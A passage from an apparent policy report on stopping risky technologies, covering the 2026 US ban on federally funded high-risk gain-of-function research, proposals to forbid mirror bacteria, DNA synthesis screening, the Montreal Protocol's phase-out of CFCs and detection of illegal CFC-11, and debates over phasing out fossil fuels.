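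The list may be this short because very little research was dangerous, or because agencies referred too little of it. Critics point to an NIH grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH had not referred the project because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. NIH later said the viruses were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic. It is still disputed whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, but suspicion of an accident turned a technical argument among virologists into a political one.

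### Benefits and risks of the experiments

Virologists who defend gain-of-function research say it shows which mutations to look for in wild viruses. When H5N1 spread through American dairy herds in 2024, scientists checked samples for mutations that earlier laboratory work had linked to infection in mammals. Similar experiments can show whether a virus is likely to become resistant to a drug, and a virus adapted to mice lets researchers test a vaccine before trying it on people. Critics accept some of this but doubt that the most dangerous experiments add much. A mutation may behave differently in another strain, few countries test enough animals to use such warnings, and no such warning has yet stopped an outbreak.

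After the 2003 SARS epidemic ended, laboratory accidents infected researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing accident led to nine cases and one death. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that it almost certainly came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a year's work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. They estimated the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each such year. Fouchier replied that they had ignored the precautions in his own laboratory, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets, and calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic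 less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is hard to believe because he assumed that several safeguards fail independently, whereas one careless or badly run laboratory can defeat them all at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate relies on guesses about how far an engineered virus would spread, but even its lower end would justify stopping an experiment unless the results were likely to save thousands of lives.

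### From the 2025 order to a funding ban

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. That summer NIH reportedly suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. The new policy was due within 120 days but arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, turned the suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding.

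The ban applies when research on a biological agent could do serious harm to society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, changing which species it infects, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Unlike the 2014 pause, the ban is not limited to three groups of viruses. If a project might produce such an outcome but probably will not, a single national board must review it before it can receive funding.

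Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls into either category, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the denials each year. Anyone whose results turn out to be dangerous must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from others for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report risky work funded from other sources, but wholly private laboratories are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules.

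NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives (NIH, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to spend more on safe facilities and training instead. If the board reads "significant negative societal consequences" narrowly, the policy would stop a few experiments like those of 2011, but a broad reading could delay routine studies of drug resistance. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so there is no count yet of the projects it has stopped.

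### The call not to create mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Mirror life would be a whole organism made of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, but the first would most probably be a bacterium.

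In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria. The 38 signatories included Nobel laureates and several people who had once hoped to create such an organism. Synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass had started work on a mirror cell around 2018. They now think the research should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable (Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*).

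Their argument, set out in a 299-page technical report, has three main steps:

- Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore go largely unnoticed in people, animals and plants, and multiply until it killed them.
- The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria also depend on molecular shape, so they might be unable to attack it.
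- Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. A mirror bacterium could live on these and might spread through soil and water, where nobody could eradicate it.

An ordinary pandemic eventually slows as survivors become immune, but a mirror bacterium might keep infecting many species at once, and people could not escape it by avoiding one another. Opponents of creating one therefore consider it an existential risk.

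The uncertainty is large because scientists are extrapolating from mirror molecules to a whole organism that no one has observed. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would find less food than its natural competitors. It might also be bad at causing disease. British government science advisers have noted that reversed molecules could hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to KZ24 News, a Russian-language site. These objections lower the probability of disaster, but settling the matter by experiment would require making the organism.

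Researchers who make mirror molecules have a more practical objection, fearing that a ban on mirror organisms would extend to the useful chemistry that leads up to them. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror drugs far more cheaply, but it would also bring a mirror cell much closer. A ban that covers only the finished organism would allow this research and may come too late, but including the ribosome would mean giving up medicines to prevent a cell that might never be made.

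The response to mirror life so far has mostly been conferences and recommendations. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. KZ24 News reports that in 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned of a possible catastrophe, the research organisation RAND published a strategy in July for stopping anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. The clearest rule is a footnote in the American policy of July 2026, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and so bars federal money for it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology, welcomed the clause as "excellent". The rule does not bind private laboratories or other countries.

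Even so, stopping mirror life would require giving up unusually little. No company sells it, no patient depends on it, and no government relies on it for defence. Armies would have little use for it as a weapon, because it could destroy their own country's crops and people as easily as the enemy's. The main loss would be one possible way to manufacture mirror drugs, and chemists can pursue other methods.

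Halting work on mirror bacteria would sacrifice little now, but that may change. According to the 2024 warning, mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and were expected to need large investments. If companies make those investments, they will have money and jobs to defend, and laboratories will have expertise they do not want to waste. Other work on synthetic cells will also make the remaining steps easier, consistent with Bostrom's completion conjecture. An early halt would be less disruptive, but it would have to be decided on weaker evidence and before all the lost benefits are known.

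### Who could check a halt to research

Funders have the most power over university laboratories. They can read a proposal before work begins, demand reports and stop paying. American grants now make compliance with the 2026 policy a condition of payment, so a false statement could count as fraud against the government. But funders depend heavily on researchers to describe their plans honestly, and they cannot monitor work at companies or foreign institutes that do not want their money.

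Journals can refuse to publish forbidden work, which would remove much of scientists' reward for doing it. But journals see the results only after the experiment is over. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave out key details of the H5N1 studies, then changed its mind the following March after seeing revised versions. Researchers can also post results online without a journal, and a company or an army may not want to publish at all.

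The third group is companies that make DNA to order. Some have screened orders for dangerous sequences since the 2000s, after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and showed how the technology could be misused (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Screening was voluntary, and a company that screened could lose business to one that saved money by not doing so.

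On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring federally funded life scientists to buy only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 units of DNA or RNA, and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, and new machines will have to refuse jobs that a government-tested screening system has not authorised. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to those buyers.

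*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the change but pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks attackers could get around the length limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not apply to machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA from scratch. The policy also does not apply outside the United States, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt similar checks if they want American customers, which could reduce leakage without a treaty.

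Together, these checks would make it hard for a university scientist to run a banned project openly, and harder for an amateur to obtain the materials. They would do much less to stop a government with its own laboratories and DNA synthesizers. Mirror life may be easier to monitor than gain-of-function research, because anyone making it would need unusual mirror-image molecules, while an influenza laboratory looks much the same whatever it is studying.

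### The cost of a broad halt to biotechnology

Some fears about biology could support a much wider halt, since the tools for altering a virus are largely the tools of modern medicine. COVID-19 vaccines give an idea of what the world would lose. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) modelled the pandemic without vaccines in 185 countries and territories. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, or 14.4 million when they based the estimate only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

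A later paper, *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (John Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025), gives a much lower total of about 2.5 million, with a range from 1.4 million to 4 million. It assumes that the disease killed a smaller share of those infected and that vaccines protected people less well, especially after the Omicron variant appeared. Watson's team simulated the virus spreading without vaccines, which required assumptions about how people would have behaved. The true number is uncertain, but even the lowest of these estimates exceeds a million lives.

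A broad halt would still have allowed some Covid vaccines. China's two main ones contained killed virus, a method that predates genetic engineering. But the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca vaccines all depended on recombinant DNA, and the analytics firm Airfinity attributed to those three about 14 million of the lives saved in Watson's higher estimate. Scientists designed the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, using earlier research on MERS. If such work had stopped in 2010, the world would have faced the same natural virus with older and slower tools.

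Whether a broad halt would save lives on balance depends on the risk of an engineered pandemic. Ord's estimate of 3% over a century, applied to 8 billion people, implies an expected toll of about 2.4 million deaths a year. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, and the chance of extinction at 0.01%, which together imply about 90,000 deaths a year. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes once a century, vaccines like those of 2021 would save an average of 25,000 to 200,000 lives a year. A halt that removed the whole danger would therefore save far more people than it killed if Ord's estimate is right, but if the forecasters are right, the loss of pandemic vaccines alone might cancel the gain.

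A halt to biotechnology would also take away medicines other than pandemic vaccines. Most insulin now comes from engineered microbes, as does the hepatitis B vaccine, which used to be made from the blood of infected people. Patients with cancer or arthritis rely on antibodies made by engineered cells, and many of these antibodies have no older substitute.

A broad halt also could not remove the whole danger. It would restrict vaccine laboratories, while a secret weapons programme could continue and release a biological weapon that other countries no longer had the skills to fight. A narrower ban on mirror organisms or a few kinds of virus experiment would leave those skills intact. The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 studies, a tiny fraction of the research that a halt to biotechnology would end.

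## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The halts to biological research mostly restrained scientists who took public money. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further and ended nearly all production of a family of profitable industrial chemicals in every country. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they are neither flammable nor poisonous.

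CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. A thinner ozone layer causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops and fisheries. These harms are less serious than extinction, although American officials argued in 1985 that ozone might suddenly collapse, with catastrophic results.

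### From the first warning to the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told US senators that the idea was "purely speculative", according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. American consumers still cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs and listened to its own large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

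International talks made little progress until 1985, when scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957. More than 60 countries met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed on a treaty before researchers had settled what caused the ozone "hole". The following year, a panel set up by NASA named CFCs as the primary cause.

### Scheduled cuts, a grace period and payments

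In Montreal, the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. They compromised on a 50% cut by 1998 and agreed to freeze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Half the old output would still have damaged the ozone layer, so protecting it depended largely on how easily members could tighten the rules later.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can bring forward the dates for a chemical already on the list by a decision that binds them all without ratification by each country. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which countries have to ratify. Expert panels, which include people from the affected industries, report on which uses have a workable substitute. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Companies could expect a good substitute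 to lead to a stricter deadline, and so to a guaranteed market for the substitute.

India and China objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for over 90% of the world's CFCs. The treaty therefore allowed poorer countries to increase their CFC use, up to a set level, for ten years before making cuts. They still had to meet the same final target as rich countries, and their deadline for CFCs was 2010.

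From 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid poorer countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007 (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). The total has since passed $4 billion, about a tenth of what the United States spent destroying its chemical weapons.

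### Why countries joined and complied

Every country benefits from the ozone layer, including those that do nothing to protect it. A government could let others pay for substitutes, keep making cheap CFCs and take the customers of factories that had closed abroad. Nobody can force a state to join a treaty, and members can leave. Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its terms must make each country better off inside it than out.

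The Montreal Protocol works partly by restricting trade. Members may not trade with non-members in CFCs or in products that contain them. The treaty also limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot close its own plants and import the same chemicals instead. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to sell. India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join. It agreed to join in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and members would help pay for the phase-out, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

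Trade sanctions often fail because they also hurt the countries that impose them, which may then back down. But treaty members had good reason to carry out their threat to ban trade, since a ban would stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks this made the threat credible, and reports that members never had to impose the ban. They dropped a plan to extend it to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts judged that this was not feasible.

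The fund's payments to poor countries made the threat of a trade ban easier to defend, because without them the ban would have looked like rich countries punishing poor ones over a problem the rich had caused. In a pamphlet for the British think tank Policy Exchange (2009), Barrett argues that the fund ensured joining did not leave poor countries worse off, while the trade ban penalized those that refused.

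Members also treated some failures to comply as funding problems. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. Foreign donors helped pay to close Russia's CFC plants, which stopped production in 2000.

### The expected costs and benefits

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the treaty with doing nothing and with American cuts alone. Sunstein reproduces its estimates, with money in 1985 dollars:

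| Policy | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% | – | – |
| US cuts alone | 10.4% | 49% | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. A forecast that long is uncertain because it depends on guesses about how people will behave in the sun and how well doctors will treat cancer in the 22nd century. The EPA also supported strict controls and may have wanted a favourable answer. But the estimated benefit was 170 times the cost, so the treaty would have been worthwhile even if the EPA had overstated the benefit a hundredfold. A separate study by President Ronald Reagan's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs,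 and it helped to settle a dispute within his administration.

Sunstein's rough global figures, based on a 1997 Canadian study, put the cost between 1987 and 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits at about $1.1 trillion. The study may have understated the benefits, because it valued each of the 333,500 deaths avoided at about $1 million, well below the range the US government uses today even after allowing for inflation.

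The American figures also complicate Barrett's explanation. The EPA estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if no other country followed, so it had little reason to cheat. Sunstein notes that several countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required. The trade ban and the fund probably mattered most for poorer countries, where use was growing. These countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, partly because skin cancer mainly affects people with light skin. Yet the treaty would eventually have achieved little without their participation. American cuts alone would have reduced the loss of ozone by only one percentage point by 2100.

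### Why the chemical companies changed sides

DuPont supported an international freeze on CFCs in 1986 and later promised to stop making them. Its motives are uncertain. It may have worried about its reputation, and CFCs were not especially profitable despite their wide use. It had also made progress with substitutes. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and were also best placed to make the replacements, so a worldwide ban would let them sell new products to their old customers.

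This also explains why DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join the treaty. Customers would have little reason to pay for a new chemical if factories in other countries could keep selling the old one. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and that the Reagan administration was supporting strict controls to help them. By the time members agreed on a full phase-out in 1990, ICI had seen the same opportunity and no longer resisted.

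The industry's support came partly from earlier regulation. The aerosol ban had already taken away much of the American companies' CFC business, so they had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to look for alternatives. Governments that wait for an industry to offer a substitute may therefore wait longer than they need to.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs remain in the air for decades or longer and still leak from old foam and equipment. A halt to such a long-lived pollutant therefore has to begin long before the damage becomes intolerable.

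WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes between 1990 and 2010. Weather affects the hole's size every year, so one small hole proves little. TASS's *Ozone hole shrinks to its smallest in decades in 2025* (2026) reports that the holes from 2020 to 2023 were exceptionally large, and that WMO attributes this mostly to natural variation.

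WMO's head, Celeste Saulo, expects the ozone layer to recover fully "within several decades". The international scientific assessment of 2022 projected a return to 1980 levels in about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic.

### The illegal production of CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade, and no inspectors search factories for illegal CFCs. Members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a chemical used mainly in insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so emissions should then have declined as the gas in old foam leaked away.

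Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) measured air at remote stations around the world and found that CFC-11 emissions had risen unexpectedly (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*). The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by 2015 to 2017 it was falling only half as fast. The researchers calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

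A slower decline could also mean that winds were carrying less of the gas up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Computer simulations suggested that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not for all of it. Two other observations pointed to new emissions:

- The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%. Most industrial gases enter the air in the north and take time to spread south, so a growing difference suggests a new northern source.
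- At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn winds bring polluted air from eastern Asia. After 2012, CFC-11 there began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases, which it had not done before.

Demolition of old buildings was an unlikely explanation, because stored CFC-11 would have had to escape at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the chemical again without reporting it.

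Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed down the source of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and computer models of the wind to trace where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Most of eastern China's increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest of the global rise is uncertain, partly because many regions have no suitable station nearby. The Conversation (2019) called for a larger network that could identify future violations sooner.

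Air samples could not identify the factories or the industry responsible. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters from the *New York Times* found evidence that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also dropped.

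Independent scientists detected a violation that the treaty's own reporting had missed, and publicity and Chinese enforcement seem to have ended most of it without trade sanctions. But emissions had been rising for about five years before the scientists discovered it. The delay did little harm because there was too little extra gas to have a major effect on the ozone layer's recovery, and the violators gained only cheaper foam.

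CFCs are also unusually easy to monitor. They have no significant natural source, they last for decades, and wind carries them to instruments in other countries. But air samples can detect only the CFCs that have escaped. Estimates of how much CFC-11 the new production had added to the stock in foam and equipment by 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

### Users kept their refrigerators

The phase-out replaced ozone-depleting chemicals without requiring people to give up the products that used them, such as refrigerators and spray cans. Where substitutes were slow to arrive, as with asthma inhalers, the treaty's members allowed exemptions. Armed forces that used halons to put out fires could draw on existing stocks while they looked for alternatives. The same approach has not worked for fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy and are much harder to replace.

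Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the ozone-depleting chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members amended the treaty to cut them as well. They could do so because engineers had found other coolants. If a dangerous technology had no good substitute, its users would have to go without its benefits, and payments like those from the Multilateral Fund would have to cover much more than new equipment.

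## Restricting the fossil-fuel industry

Coal, oil and natural gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and burning them is the main cause of global warming. Campaigners therefore want a treaty to phase them out, and some regard warming as a threat to civilisation. Unlike the companies that made CFCs, most fossil-fuel producers have no substitute to sell to the same customers.

### Whether climate change is an existential risk

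Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand, the same as his figure for nuclear war. He looked for ways warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable and found none that seemed likely. He argues that even after 20°C of warming, many coastal areas would not reach the combination of heat and humidity that people cannot survive.

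Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, reply in effect that nobody has studied the worst outcomes enough to be so confident. They found that reports by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) give little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, relative to its probability. They want research on whether warming could cause mass deaths through famine, disease, war and extreme weather, and on how one such shock might set off others. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with high emissions and fast population growth, 2 billion would by 2070, and the affected areas would include parts of two nuclear-armed states. The paper gives no probability of extinction.

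Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that catastrophic climate scenarios deserve study but think scientists and the public already give them too much weight. They point to heavy use of RCP8.5, an emissions scenario that assumes enormous growth in coal burning. Kemp and colleagues replied that the risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides may be partly right, since climate scientists can rely too much on an extreme emissions scenario and still say little about how societies would break down under it.

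Recent evidence has made the hottest outcomes less likely but has not ruled them out. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, the IPCC now estimates that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming, a narrower range than before. Thawing permafrost could release methane and add to the warming, but scientists do not know by how much.

Cremer and Kemp criticise the usual "threat-based models", in which researchers take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Disaster specialists also ask how exposed people are, how well they can cope and how governments will respond. A drought that a country could endure in peacetime might be much deadlier if it helped to start a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Ord accepts part of this criticism, since he treats some dangers as "risk factors" that make other catastrophes more likely.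 The objection is sound, but accounting for these factors makes the risk even harder to estimate, because any figure then depends on guesses about wars and governments as well as the climate.

### A treaty proposal and the Santa Marta conference

The proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is named after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, became the first country to call for it in 2022. Its supporters want a binding agreement to end the expansion of coal, oil and gas, wind down existing production fairly and pay for the change in poorer countries (Fossil Fuel Treaty's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*). The number of governments behind it rose from 18 in April 2026 to 30 in November, with Kenya, Ghana, Nepal and Panama among the newest (Anadolu's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*).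 They have no treaty text yet, and none of the largest producers has joined them.

Supporters also cite a 2025 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice said that a state may act unlawfully if it fails to protect the climate from fossil-fuel production, licences or subsidies. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they can influence national courts.

A larger group of countries met in Santa Marta, a Colombian coal port, in April 2026. The 57 participants make up about a third of the world economy (Dunne's *Santa Marta* (2026)) and account for roughly 30% of world energy demand and 20% of supply (Government of the Netherlands' *Transitioning away from fossil fuels conference concludes with 5 key deliverables* (2026)). Colombia and the Netherlands hosted the meeting and chose whom to invite based partly on which countries had supported a fossil-fuel "roadmap" at the previous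 UN climate talks. They did not invite China, Russia or the United States.

The Santa Marta conference produced a scientific panel and working groups on national plans, finance and trade, but no binding commitments. The hosts' summary did not mention the proposed treaty. France presented a plan to stop using coal for electricity by 2027, oil by 2045 and gas by 2050, according to Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'*. Willing countries could speak more openly there than in a meeting that needed everyone's consent, and Panama's envoy called the format "groundbreaking". But the conference could not restrain the producers who stayed away. Colombia left the coalition within months, after its voters elected a president who wanted more oil and gas.

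### What the UN climate conferences agreed

The Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions, does not mention fossil fuels. Its members first named all fossil fuels in a joint decision at COP28, the 2023 conference in Dubai. The decision calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they add. The word "phaseout" was dropped after delegates argued into the final hours, according to S&P Global (2023).

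At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap to carry this out. They did not get one, and the final text referred to the Dubai decision without repeating its phrase about fossil fuels (Vanguard, *What did countries agree to at COP30?*, 2025). Brazil offered to write a voluntary roadmap instead and published it on 3 November 2026 (Paraguassu, *Brazil wraps up COP30 with fossil fuel, forest roadmaps*, 2026).

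COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, that month, ended without an overall political agreement. The last draft did not mention fossil fuels but kept references to capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, which opponents feared would justify continued fossil-fuel production (Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026)). The European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the draft. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries adopted a target of getting 35% of final energy use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

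Accounts of the failure differ. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group of countries for blocking any reference to fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and say many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. People close to the Turkish presidency said Saudi Arabia had agreed to a reference based on earlier decisions, but the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).

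If that last account is right, the words "fossil fuels" were not the only obstacle. The treaty campaign wanted those words too, but it accused rich countries of demanding them while refusing to pay. It quotes the EU's climate commissioner as calling any talk of new money "dead in the water". These conferences work by consensus, so a few countries that expect to lose from a phase-out can block a decision.

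### An immediate halt

Stopping all use of fossil fuels at once would be catastrophic. They generate more than half of the world's electricity and power nearly all its ships, aircraft, lorries and tractors. In 2026, American and Israeli attacks on Iran set off an energy crisis that drove oil prices to their highest level since early 2022, according to TAG24's *Fossil fuel exit talks wrap in Colombia*. Nearly a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran (Down To Earth, *Countries representing one-third of global GDP move to operationalise fossil fuel phase-down*, 2026). An immediate halt would remove all coal and gas, and about five times as much oil as a complete closure of the strait.

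Food production would suffer most. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from ammonia, which they produce by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. About 70% of the world's ammonia uses hydrogen from natural gas, and most of the rest uses hydrogen from coal. In 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that this fertiliser fed about 48% of humanity, which today would be almost 4 billion people. Not all of them would starve without it, because farmers could use more manure and people could eat crops that now feed animals. But farmers would also lose the fuel for their machinery, and nobody could carry much grain to the places that ran short. The famine could approach the scale of the one that Xia and colleagues modelled for a large nuclear war.

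Factories can also make ammonia with hydrogen split from water using electricity. This method costs more and still supplies a tiny share of the market, so replacing gas would take many years. The treaty's supporters accept that delay and propose a managed phase-out.

### What a phase-out would cost and save

Most of the cost of a phase-out comes early, because solar and wind farms are expensive to build but need no fuel. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated in 2021 that reaching net zero by 2050 would require energy investment to reach about $5 trillion a year by 2030. McKinsey's 2022 estimate was $9.2 trillion a year, partly because the consultancy counted a wider range of equipment. That was $3.5 trillion more than the world was then spending on the same equipment. Down To Earth reports that investment in the energy transition reached a record $2.4 trillion in 2024.

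The net cost is lower than the investment, because the investment also saves fuel. Colombia's roadmap, which a British-led team presented at Santa Marta, estimated that the country would have to invest an extra $10 billion a year on average but could save $23 billion a year by 2050. In its 2022 report, the IPCC put the loss of world output in 2050 at 1.3 to 2.7% if countries limited warming to 2°C, and 2.6 to 4.2% for 1.5°C, before counting any climate damage avoided. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year, losses of this size mean the world would reach the same income between six months and two years later. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford estimated in the same year that a fast transition would instead save about $12 trillion by 2050, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become cheaper much faster than most models assumed. Their result depends on this trend continuing and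 on power grids handling much more wind and solar power.

Economists measure avoided climate damage with the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated it at $190, with a range of $120 to $340 depending on how heavily the agency discounted future harm. An earlier official figure was $51, and the first Trump administration used $1 to $7, mainly because it counted only damage within the United States and discounted the future more steeply. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry. At $190 a tonne, a year's emissions do about $7.2 trillion of damage, twice the extra spending McKinsey estimated. At $51 they do $1.9 trillion, about half that spending. The comparison is rough because the social cost of carbon applies to one extra tonne, not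 a whole year's emissions, and because the spending also saves fuel.

Estimates of the total damage from warming are no more settled. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a prominent paper that projected climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years, after other researchers traced part of the result to faulty data for Uzbekistan.

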